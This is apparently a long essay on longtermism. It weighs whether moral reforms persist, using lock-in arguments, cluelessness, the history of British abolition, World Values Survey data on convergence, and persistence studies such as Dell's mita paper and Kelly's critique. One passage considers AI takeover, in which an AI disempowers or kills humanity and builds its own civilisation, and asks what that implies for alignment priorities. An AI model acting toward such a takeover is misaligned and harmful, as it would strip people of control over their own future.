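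All of these could count as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition if they greatly reduced uncertainty about the long run. That would make premise 3 close to true. But "lock-in" would then include a society that keeps arguing and changing its laws, and the fact that present values are mistaken is no reason to think such a society dangerous. If lock-in instead means that one ideology or ruling group stays in place indefinitely, which is nearer to Karnofsky's use of the word, premise 4 is plausible but premise 3 is false. The argument seems to work only because it uses "lock-in" in a different sense in each premise.

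### Dangerous compared with what?

Some of the best support for premise 4 comes from people who reject the overall argument. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. Moral progress may also depend on new people who form their views without too much pressure from their elders. If a society could design its successors to share its moral opinions, it might lose its best way of finding out that those opinions were wrong.

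*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which lock-in does more harm than a risk of extinction. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. With the government, the future is worth 95% of what it could have been, compared with an expected 99% without it. Refusing the government is better unless the extinction risk is above 5%.

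But refusing to lock anything in doesn't ensure the future stays open, because other people may lock in something worse. MacAskill gives a long list of rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. MacAskill sees no reason why people who have secured power for a short time wouldn't try to keep it a little longer. They might think it reckless to leave their values unprotected, since fascists could take over later.

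As MacAskill notes, a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy, which limits what the reply can justify. Tyler John, another participant in Tremlett's symposium, offered the view, which he called cynical and oversimplified, that attempts to change civilisation's trajectory are "just longterm power grabs" by people with certain values. If everyone tried to lock in their own values before anyone else could, the least scrupulous group would have a good chance of winning. The risk from others is a reason to delay lock-in, spread power widely and encourage moral reflection beforehand, all of which Forethought recommends. It is a much weaker reason to act first on one's own best guess.

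Some readers of MacAskill's essay doubt that the threat of lock-in is so serious, because actors who fix their values forever should eventually lose to rivals who keep adapting. This objection has some force where there are rivals, but much less for a world government without competitors or settlers in a star system that nobody else can capture. A regime could also keep its aims fixed while constantly changing its methods.

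### Whether extinction and AI takeover are different

Many longtermists accept that the effects of efforts to improve values wash out, but they make an exception for preventing extinction. In their view, people can support preventing extinction if they believe that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, without having to predict which civilisation would be better.

MacAskill argues that extinction isn't such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually develop advanced intelligence and rebuild a technological civilisation. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time. If no other species did so, he thinks there is still about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50%, the chance that this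 part of the cosmos would stay empty is 25%. Preventing human extinction is then worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody else could take humanity's place.

The 75% figure assumes that the replacement civilisations would be as good as humanity's on average. If they were half as good, the reduction would be 37.5%. If they were more than a third better, human survival would make the long-run future worse in expectation. So even someone who works only on preventing extinction has to judge how good different civilisations would be.

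Mogensen disputes the first estimate. He finds it plausible that evolution would be very unlikely to produce another species with a technological culture that accumulates over generations. Even if that chance were zero, the possibility of aliens would still reduce the value of preventing extinction by half. MacAskill adds that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability. These doubts change the size of the reduction, but we would still need to compare civilisations unless the chance of aliens is also negligible.

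MacAskill and Mogensen also disagree about whether lock-in or extinction is more likely. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He gives a 1–5% chance that this century will see a point of no return, after which Earth's technologically capable life dies out for good. Mogensen said he hadn't thought about the question much, but his first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

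A selective sceptic has even more trouble explaining why AI takeover would be bad for the long run. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who says this would be bad for the long run is judging that one civilisation would be worse than another and that the difference would last. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if nothing short of the end of human-originating civilisation has a lasting effect, the priority should be the survival of that civilisation, even if AI runs it. That would remove the long-run case for work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which Ord's *The Precipice* lists as the highest priority. There would still be a strong case for preventing a takeover that might kill everyone alive.

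A defender of the exception can reply that all human-led futures may resemble one another much more than they resemble one led by AI. It could then be reasonable to judge an AI civilisation worse without knowing whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. It's fair to say that the first judgement may be easier than the second, although MacAskill thinks that human-led futures also vary dramatically in value. But a defender who makes this reply gives up the general claim that nobody can predict or influence the quality of the far future.

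This comparison only works against people who exempt extinction or AI takeover from their scepticism. Schwitzgebel exempts neither, so he can accept the comparison and remain sceptical about every case in it.

### Effects that last but may be good or bad

Even if an effect lasts, we may not be able to tell whether it is good. Greaves thinks this is not a serious problem for most unforeseeable effects. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her. Since we have no reason to think either act is more likely to have that result, we should give the two possibilities equal probability, and they cancel out in expectation.

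Greaves calls the harder cases "complex cluelessness". In these cases, there are substantial reasons to expect one option to have better indirect effects, substantial reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is distributing bed nets against malaria. Nets save children's lives, which may also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These indirect effects could be larger than the benefit to the children. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

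A ban on cages for hens is a similar case. It might teach people that animals matter, and later generations might extend that concern to wild animals or digital minds. It might also make people comfortable with eating eggs, and so help animal farming survive longer. Both stories are plausible, and few historical cases would help anyone choose between them.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, suggests that when evidence is this ambiguous, a rational person may have to use a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. He then applies the "maximality rule", under which one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every estimate in the set. Suppose the reasonable estimates of a campaign's effect on the chance of a good long-run future range from an increase of three in a million to a decrease of one in a million. The rule then permits both running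 the campaign and doing nothing.

Mogensen argues that even a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer a charity that saves a child's life for about $4,500 to one that grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. He expects attempts to change civilisation's long-run path to face the same difficulty, since nobody can observe their results. He admits that he can't prove that a rational person's estimates must spread so widely, and he relies on intuition for this claim. Readers who find his conclusion about the two charities absurd may reasonably take it as evidence against such widely spread estimates or against the rule.

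Thorstad describes a case where the effect of an intervention became hard to judge within a few years. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, invested at least $30 million in OpenAI to try to steer the AI industry towards safety. By late 2023 they had lost their seats on its board. Thorstad suggests that the money may turn out to have helped a company that develops dangerous AI.

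Cluelessness is a separate problem from washing out, and lock-in does not solve it. A permanent effect that is as likely to be bad as good has no expected value. But in some cases there is more reason to expect one than the other. MacAskill expects a global dictatorship to be unusually bad because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. It is easier to be confident that preventing such a regime would be good than to say which moral opinions people should hold in 10,000 years.

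### What is left of the objection

Premise 1 holds if "effects" means differences to the expected value of the future, not the survival of the reform itself. Premise 2 is a reasonable default, and Thorstad is probably right that most attempts to do good won't overcome it. Premise 3 is false if "lock-in" is used in the strict sense, which is the sense that makes premise 4 plausible. Premise 4 is a strong reason not to make today's moral opinions permanent, but a weak reason to oppose renewable rules, temporary bans or efforts to improve a lock-in that others are likely to cause.

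So efforts to improve future values don't have to be either futile or dangerous. Someone who proposes a particular reform for the sake of the far future still has to explain what will make its influence last, and why that influence is more likely to be good than bad. For most reforms, the second will probably be harder to explain.

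## Historical cases of moral change: contingent or bound to happen?

As the earlier models showed, a moral reform can stop making a difference either because later generations undo it or because they would have made the same change anyway.

Longtermists argue about the abolition of slavery more than any other case, partly because it has lasted so well. No country permits slavery today, although people still practise it illegally. Abolition was less secure at first. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it ended there permanently only in 1848. But for the past century or more, the main dispute has been whether slavery would have ended anyway and, if so, how much later.

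### How the British campaign succeeded

Slavery existed in ancient Greece and Rome, in the Islamic world and across much of Asia, and people often had moral doubts about it. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes the opposition before the eighteenth century as challenges to specific practices. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans in the sixteenth century. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled whenever they could, but no movement of free people in that period tried to abolish slavery everywhere.

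Some Quakers in the American colonies began to object to slavery in the 1680s and 1690s because it depended on violence and produced wealth and pride, all of which their faith distrusted. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, but they did not bar slaveholders from membership until the 1760s and 1770s. At first they wanted only to purify their own community.

The same arguments failed in Barbados, which had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century and an economy built on slave-grown sugar. In the northern mainland colonies, slaves usually made up 5–10% of the population, so people could question slavery without threatening the social order. This is about as close as we can get to a controlled comparison in this history, and it suggests that the Quakers' beliefs weren't enough by themselves.

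In 1772 an English court ruled in the Somerset case that slaveholders could not ship slaves out of the country, and people took this to mean that English common law did not recognise slavery. During the American Revolution, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so both sides had a political reason to call it wrong. After Britain lost the war, its elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire, and critics of slavery could raise questions that hardly anyone had raised before.

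In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties, made this his life's work, and Brown credits him with being the first to imagine a national public movement. Within a few years Parliament was receiving large numbers of petitions, and people across the country were boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign. It succeeded in 1807 largely because the prime minister, William Pitt, had died the year before, and the short-lived ministry that followed happened to include several supporters of abolition.

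Abolitionists had expected slavery itself to decline once the trade stopped, but it didn't. They campaigned for a register of slaves, then for milder treatment, then for gradual emancipation, and finally for immediate emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832, which Parliament passed for unrelated reasons, widened the franchise and weakened the slaveholders' allies. In 1833 the new Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and paid the slaveholders for the people it freed.

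### Which step was the unlikely one?

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) is the best-known argument that British abolitionism was contingent. Brown thinks the least likely step was that a movement began at all. Most Britons who thought about slavery already found it distasteful. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compares them to people today who know that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway. Disapproval had led to almost no action until the American Revolution made slavery a political issue and people with other aims took up the cause. Evangelicals, for example, hoped that campaigning against slavery would help make piety fashionable.

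After it formed, the movement lobbied for nearly fifty years, and a defeat in any one year mattered less because the campaigners could wait for a friendlier government. Brown agrees that some legislative attack on slavery was far more likely once the movement existed. If he is right, the outcome was easiest to change in the 1780s, and a supporter who joined in 1825 probably made much less difference than one who joined in 1785.

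The main rival explanation is economic. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. The historian Seymour Drescher countered in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave economy was thriving when Parliament ended the slave trade. Most specialists now agree with Drescher about profits, although *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy 2023) notes that Williams's point about free-market ideology has held up better. Drescher later gave mass petitioning much of the credit for abolition. Brown says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

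Drescher's result shows that slavery wasn't about to die of unprofitability in 1807, but not that nobody else would have attacked it by 1850 or 1900. Brown himself says that if he had to defend a structural explanation, he would look to the growth of democracy, which brought into politics people who were rich enough to take part but not rich enough to own slaves, and who resented those who did. He also thinks historians still haven't settled how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution, which began in the same country at about the same time.

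Another structural argument is that machines and office work would eventually have made slavery pointless. Brown finds this unconvincing because slaves were never used only for farm work, and a modern economy would still have had uses for people who couldn't refuse. Roman slaves worked as bureaucrats, other societies built armies out of captive boys, and owners everywhere used slaves for sex and as status symbols.

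### What MacAskill takes from the case

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses abolition to argue that moral progress isn't automatic. He relies heavily on Brown but, as Wyman-McCarthy observes, shifts the emphasis from how unusual the moment was to the choices activists made. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to imitate the abolitionists, because reformers can choose to be brave and persistent but can't choose circumstances such as their country's recent loss of an empire.

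Other critics object to MacAskill's choice of historical figures. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that he singles out Benjamin Lay, an eccentric early Quaker campaigner, and never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in what became Haiti. According to this critic, MacAskill's story about moral entrepreneurs leaves out revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveowners. An essay published by Bunk, a history website, defends Williams's view that the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, was what led to abolition.

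In Haiti, enslaved people overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas without relying on the British Parliament. It isn't obvious whether this suggests that abolition was contingent or bound to happen. If slavery always produces rebels, the pressure to end it never stops, and its end looks less like luck. But enslaved people had been rebelling for thousands of years, and slavery had survived.

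### How much of this is guesswork

A case study can establish the order of events and what the participants wanted. It can also rule out factually wrong explanations, as Drescher did with the claim that declining profits led to abolition. It is harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He acknowledges that nobody can prove or disprove his view that abolition was very unlikely.

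Suppose that no movement to abolish slavery everywhere arose in the 5,000 years before 1780. By the rule of thumb used earlier for societies that never reverse a value, the yearly chance of such a movement was probably below 0.06%. At that rate, if the British movement had failed to start, the average wait for another would have been more than 1,600 years. But this assumes that the chance was the same in 1780 as in ancient Egypt. If printing, wealth and elections had raised it to 2% a year, the average wait would have been about fifty years. The record before 1780 can't show which estimate is closer, because the difference depends on how much recent changes had raised the chance.

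Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. If the abolitionists ended it a hundred years early, they spared several generations from slavery, an immense achievement, but a hundred years is 0.01% of a million years. Brown doesn't say that slavery would have ended after those hundred years, and he rejects the idea that its end was inevitable at any date. Even so, his evidence about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries can't show that slavery would have lasted long enough to meet MacAskill's standard for persistent path dependence.

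### Two changes for comparison

Some moral rules seem much easier to arrive at. Christians in Western Europe came to regard enslaving other Christians as unacceptable, and every system of Islamic law forbids Muslims to enslave other Muslims. The two cases aren't fully independent, since the religions have common roots and their followers spent centuries in contact around the Mediterranean. But many communities have reason to adopt such a rule, because it protects the people who make it. An early campaigner for it probably affected only when it was adopted. The rule fell far short of abolition, and people found ways round it. Some Muslim rulers on the southern edge of the Sahara, for instance, decided that neighbours who called themselves Muslims weren't real Muslims and so could be enslaved.

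*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes how Mormons reversed their view of polygamy. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put the church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it, though the change began with pressure from a more powerful group.

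Abolition spread partly in this way too. After 1815 Britain used its navy and diplomats against other countries' slave trades, and Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would otherwise have had movements to end theirs. He even says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, though Haiti seems to be a counterexample. But if he is even roughly right, the agreement of nearly two hundred countries is much weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because most of them were copying or obeying one country. It would also mean that a small group in London had far more influence than it could have had in a weaker state.

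### What surveys show about convergence

The World Values Survey has recorded the views of representative samples on morality, religion and politics since 1981, and now covers more than a hundred countries. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used it to argue that economic development moves people away from obedience to the group and towards self-expression and individual autonomy. Christian Welzel, who worked with him, calls these newer values "emancipative" and argues that wealth and security encourage them, and that they in turn support democracy. If this holds everywhere, industrialisation would probably have turned people against slavery sooner or later.

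When 80,000 Hours put the argument to Brown, he said he gave it no weight. He pointed out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that the rich empires of around 1900 depended on oppression in Africa and Asia. The first example isn't very good evidence against Inglehart's theory, which is about what happens after industry has made ordinary people secure, but the second is a bigger problem for it.

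Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested the idea of convergence in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They used the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey, with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries covered at least twice between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the earliest surveys to 18% in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%.

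New countries joining the survey don't explain the divergence, because Jackson and Medvedev also found it among 33 countries that took part in each of the last three decades. Values in those countries diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, and then the divergence levelled off. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout, as Inglehart would expect. But neighbouring countries became more alike, and growing richer seemed to affect regions differently. Income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

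Hong Kong still moved in the same direction as Canada, though. If all countries' values are moving toward the same point but started at different times, they will diverge before they converge, so forty years of divergence doesn't refute Inglehart. Pakistan's answers about obedience are harder to explain this way. At the least, the surveys don't support the claim that the world's values are already visibly converging.

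### Moral truth, self-interest and security

The philosopher Michael Huemer looks at a much longer period and argues that the best explanation for societies becoming more liberal is that people have gradually recognised moral truths. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021) sets out his argument. By liberalism he means recognising people's moral equality, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that the change has been too fast for biological evolution to be the cause, and that purely cultural explanations would need an implausible set of coincidences. If he is right, campaigners for liberal values bring forward changes that would have happened later without them.

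Nathan Cofnas replies that self-interest and empathy are enough to explain the trend. People at the bottom of a hierarchy dislike being abused and resist it, and people find it easier to empathise with others as their societies become richer and less violent. Neither process depends on moral truth. Arvan thinks this defeats Huemer's argument for moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants. But he adds that if moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest, people pursuing their interests have been discovering them all along.

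The dispute about truth matters less for persistence than it might seem, because on any of these accounts a society that lost its liberal values would have some tendency to recover them. The accounts differ in whom the mechanism can help. Cofnas's depends on people who can resist, and Forethought points out that much past progress came from groups who protested, went on strike and organised. Animals in factory farms can't do these things. Such farms did not exist in 1900, and in 2025 they slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals. Companies may one day design digital minds that never complain about their treatment. The success of a campaign against cages may therefore be more contingent than that of a campaign for votes, because hens can't campaign for themselves if humans fail.

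In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human moral psychology evolved to respond flexibly to the environment. When people face disease, scarcity or attack by other groups, or believe that they do, they tend to restrict their concern to their own group. When life is secure, they can extend it to strangers and animals. Inclusive values might then last only as long as the security does, so a reformer who wants them to endure would need to protect that security as well as promote the values.

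Forethought thinks liberal values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically. It worries that this advantage could disappear after AGI, when human labour may have no economic value.

### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would, even under good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They think present agreement is weak evidence that people's views will converge, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

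Reflection can be modeled as a random walk through the space of possible views. In that model, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but people with different starting intuitions might choose different advisers or ignore advice they found repellent.

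Their more general argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, these truths may be so alien to ordinary human wishes that people will avoid learning them, or will learn them and not care. If there are none, it's hard to see why different people's reflections should lead to the same conclusions. To converge, even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to agree on exactly which experiences, in which kinds of minds, contain the most of it.

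The best reply is that reflection doesn't look random. People who change their minds after long thought can often give reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and most of us would sooner move towards the view of a thoughtful person who has spent years on a question than expect them to move towards ours. This suggests that good arguments have some influence on what people conclude. A sceptic can answer that the people we have observed are all human, often share a culture, and feel pressure to conform, so their agreement may not extend much further. Moorhouse himself, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, says that trusting future processes to converge may be less tenable than it first appears, but isn't "totally doomed".

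Even a weak pull toward the best-supported view would greatly reduce how far people's views drift apart. Suppose two people start with the same view and each takes 10,000 random steps along a line. They will typically end up about 140 steps apart. If each also moves 1% of the way to the best-supported view at every step, the typical gap settles at about 10 steps. Whether 10 steps is close enough depends on how narrow the target is, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is very narrow.

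Full agreement may not be necessary, because even a small minority with the right view could trade with everyone else. For example, people who wanted a pleasant, recognisably human society might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who wanted as much happiness as possible. Forethought considers this a more realistic hope than widespread convergence, although groups might also extort resources by threatening to create whatever others most hate. Early effort could matter a great deal here, because it might determine whether anyone taking part in the trades cares about digital minds at all.

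Widespread convergence would make early effort matter much less. In Tarsney's example, the expected effect of an early push never fades in a random walk with no pull, but fades exponentially with the 1% pull. So the lack of convergence that makes Moorhouse and MacAskill pessimistic about the future would also make early influence last longer. If they are wrong and reflection does lead people to similar values, even a global dictator might eventually bring about an excellent future, as a surprising number of their early readers believed. Campaigners could still prevent a great deal of suffering in the meantime, but their long-run influence would come mainly from helping civilisation survive, keeping it free to reflect, and making powerful people more likely to act on what they learn.

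## Statistical studies of effects that lasted for centuries

In what they call the persistence literature, economists study whether old events still have effects today. They look for an event that affected some places but not similar places nearby, then compare the two groups now. If the places were alike before the event, a difference between them today is probably an effect of it. This comparison is a partial substitute for an experiment nobody can run, such as repeating the eighteenth century without the abolitionists.

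### Both sides of a boundary in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, Spain's mita system forced more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities beyond a fixed boundary sent nobody. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used that boundary to test whether the mita still affects how people live.

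Dell uses a regression discontinuity design. Climate, soil and customs usually change gradually across a landscape, so if living standards jump at an old administrative line, the rule that applied on one side is the likely cause. She fits a smooth curve to the gradual changes and measures the jump that remains at the boundary. The method fails if something else changes suddenly there. Much of the mita boundary follows a steep edge of the Andes, where altitude changes too, so Dell studied only a stretch in southern Peru where it doesn't. Spanish inspectors had set taxes according to what each district could afford, and in 1572 the two sides of this stretch owed similar amounts.

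Nearly 200 years after the mita ended, household consumption was about 25% lower on the side that had supplied miners, and stunted growth was about six percentage points more common among schoolchildren. The result for children is firmer because it is based on the heights of about 100,000 children, while the consumption figure comes from about 1,000 households. With the most flexible curve, the consumption gap was just as large but not statistically significant.

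Dell attributes much of the effect to land ownership. Spain discouraged large estates, or haciendas, inside the mita area to stop landowners from competing for miners. Landowners outside the area had secure property and political connections, and Dell suggests that this is why those districts got more roads. Paved roads now reach 40% of the districts outside the area but only 18% of those inside, where farmers are more likely to grow food only for their own households.

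Other parts of the effect disappeared. People inside the area had less schooling in 1940, but by 2001 there was little sign of a gap. In 1989, when Maoist guerrillas urged voters to cast blank or spoiled ballots, such votes were about 11 percentage points more common inside the area. By 2002 that difference had disappeared, but the difference in roads remained.

An effect can last for centuries and still be very hard to direct toward a chosen goal. Someone in 1573 might have guessed that forced labour would do lasting harm, but probably not that the harm would come from a shortage of big landowners. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff blamed unequal landholding for Latin America's slow growth. If Dell is right, a reformer who shared their view and broke up the estates in 1700 might have left the region with fewer roads.

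### Attitudes that outlasted their causes

Similar studies of attitudes, rather than roads, have found centuries-old differences in trust, prejudice and beliefs about women. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) starts from the fact that people could partly protect themselves from slave raiders by trading their own neighbours for guns. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Relatives or friends had sold almost a fifth of them.

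Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slaves' ethnic origins with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. People whose ethnic groups had lost more members to the slave trade were less trusting of their relatives, neighbours and local councils. A one-standard-deviation increase in slave exports was associated with a fall in trust of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. This effect is small, and slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

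Perhaps the groups that lost the most people to the slave trade had trusted one another less to begin with. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the sea, because traders took more slaves from groups near the coast. Africans whose ancestors lived further inland are more trusting today. In ten Asian countries, which had no such trade, trust in local government was unrelated to distance from the coast.

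*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) has the longest gap between two measurements, at almost 600 years. It compares 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, and people in 72% of these towns attacked their Jewish neighbours, often killing whole communities. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in the towns where this had happened as in the others, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high.

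Those ratios make the effect of the past look larger than it was. Only about 20 of the towns had an attack in the 1920s, so more than nine in ten towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack then. The correlation between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote is 0.13, so the pogroms account for less than 2% of the variation in that vote between towns.

Towns that attacked Jews during the plague had averaged 0.48 earlier attacks, compared with 0.32 in other towns. Voigtländer and Voth treat the plague pogroms as a sign of existing hatred, not as its source. Their study therefore shows that a difference in attitudes lasted, but preventing a pogrom in 1349 might not have changed how the town voted in 1928.

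A third study concerns a much older practice. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea that farming with a plough, which takes more strength than farming with a hoe, pushed women out of the fields and led people to see the home as women's proper place. They found that the descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes about gender today, and that fewer of the women work outside the home, enter politics or run businesses. Societies with unequal attitudes might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so they also compared places by whether their soil and climate suited the crops that benefit most from ploughing, and found a similar result.

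An effect's persistence is how long it continues after its cause has stopped. People in some regions ploughed for thousands of years, but most of them stopped only recently, so in many countries the plough's effect has persisted for a few generations, not millennia. The slave trade likewise lasted more than 400 years, but Nunn and Wantchekon measured trust only about a century after it ended, and they say the effect may be temporary.

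They compare it with the division of Germany. After 45 years of communism, East Germans favoured government intervention in the economy more than West Germans did. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear after reunification.

### How families and towns pass attitudes on

Mistrust could persist because parents teach it to their children, or because the slave trade left behind weak courts and dishonest officials, which give people good reason to be wary. Nunn and Wantchekon separated these explanations by looking at the 45% of people who no longer lived where their ancestors had. If institutions were the main cause, these people's mistrust should depend mostly on how the slave trade had affected the place where they now lived. That did matter, but the slave trade's effect on their ancestors mattered roughly two to four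 times as much.

Alesina and colleagues made a similar comparison among the children of immigrants to the United States, who grew up under the same laws and in the same economy. Those whose ancestors had used the plough were still less supportive of equality between men and women, and the women were less likely to have jobs. This is good evidence that families pass such attitudes on, but it covers only the first generation born in America, so it doesn't show whether their great-grandchildren would hold the same attitudes.

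In Germany, town life helped families pass down old hatreds. People in Deggendorf, Bavaria, celebrated a 1337 attack on the town's Jewish community every year until 1968. Most of the towns were also small, and few outsiders moved in or married into them.

The link with the Middle Ages weakened or disappeared where these conditions changed. Voigtländer and Voth found essentially no persistence in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Germany, and less than usual in southern towns that were open to trade. They also found none in cities that grew unusually fast between 1750 and 1933. Trade may have made tolerance profitable, but they give more weight to migration, because the fast-growing cities grew by taking in outsiders.

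This can be reconciled with the American evidence, in which attitudes survived a move across an ocean, if attitudes belong to families more than to places. A family that moves to Hamburg brings its attitudes along, and after enough families have done so, the city's medieval history predicts little about its residents' attitudes. If a reformer changes one town's values, the effect may therefore spread and thin out as people move, and a comparison of towns would miss it.

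### Traditions in stable and unstable environments

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) suggest that how long a society keeps its traditions depends on how useful they have been. Customs that worked for people's grandparents will probably work for them too if the environment hardly changes between generations, but if it changes a great deal, people do better to find things out for themselves.

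"Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change" (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) measures how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with more variation now consider tradition less important, and their cultures have changed more. The pattern appears both between countries and between ethnic groups in the same country.

A recent re-examination has weakened this result. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the article's description of its individual-level analysis with the code and found several major inconsistencies. Giuliano and Nunn's earlier correction had left some of these in place, and they affected a substantial portion of the data. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, they found "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.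 The general idea remains plausible but needs better evidence.

If the idea is right, a period of very rapid change should weaken traditions. If advanced AI transformed work, family life and politics within twenty years, parents' beliefs would be a poor guide for their children, and a moral reform achieved shortly beforehand might fade faster than one achieved in 1300. Harmful traditions would also become easier to end.

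However, this may not happen quickly. The study covers seventy generations, and it links people's respect for tradition to their ancestors' climate, not to how fast their own lives are changing. A society with a long history of stability might keep its customs for some time after they stopped being useful.

### Patterns that come from the map

The most serious statistical criticism of this literature comes from the economist Morgan Kelly, and it concerns spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to be alike in most respects. Suppose a study covers 200 towns in ten regions, and the towns in each region are practically identical. The study has about ten independent observations, not 200, so a formula that treats the towns as independent will understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 4.5 (√20). If that formula gives a t statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error)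 of 5, the result looks like one that chance alone would produce less than once in a million tries. The correct t statistic is about 1.1, and chance produces a value at least that far from zero more than a quarter of the time.

Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, generated artificial maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values. When he used one map to predict another, he often got highly significant results, although the two were unrelated. He then examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, noise of this kind often explained the modern data better than the real historical variable did.

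A second analysis, Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020), applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024) continues the argument with a new regression method.

Kelly lists the findings on German pogroms, African mistrust and Peruvian poverty among those he wants to question. Nunn and Wantchekon anticipated part of the problem by adjusting for similarity between places less than five degrees apart, using a formula by the econometrician Timothy Conley, and their margins of error hardly changed. But Conley and Kelly co-wrote the 2024 paper, which argues that studies in this literature may not have controlled adequately for spurious correlation. Dell compared close neighbours, which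 deals directly with gradual trends, but her consumption result lost statistical significance when she allowed for those trends most flexibly.

The evidence on people who moved is harder to dismiss as a geographic coincidence, but it shows only that families carry attitudes with them, not where those attitudes came from. If people in coastal West Africa were less trusting for some reason other than the slave trade, their descendants would have taken that mistrust inland too. The lack of a coastal pattern in Asia makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

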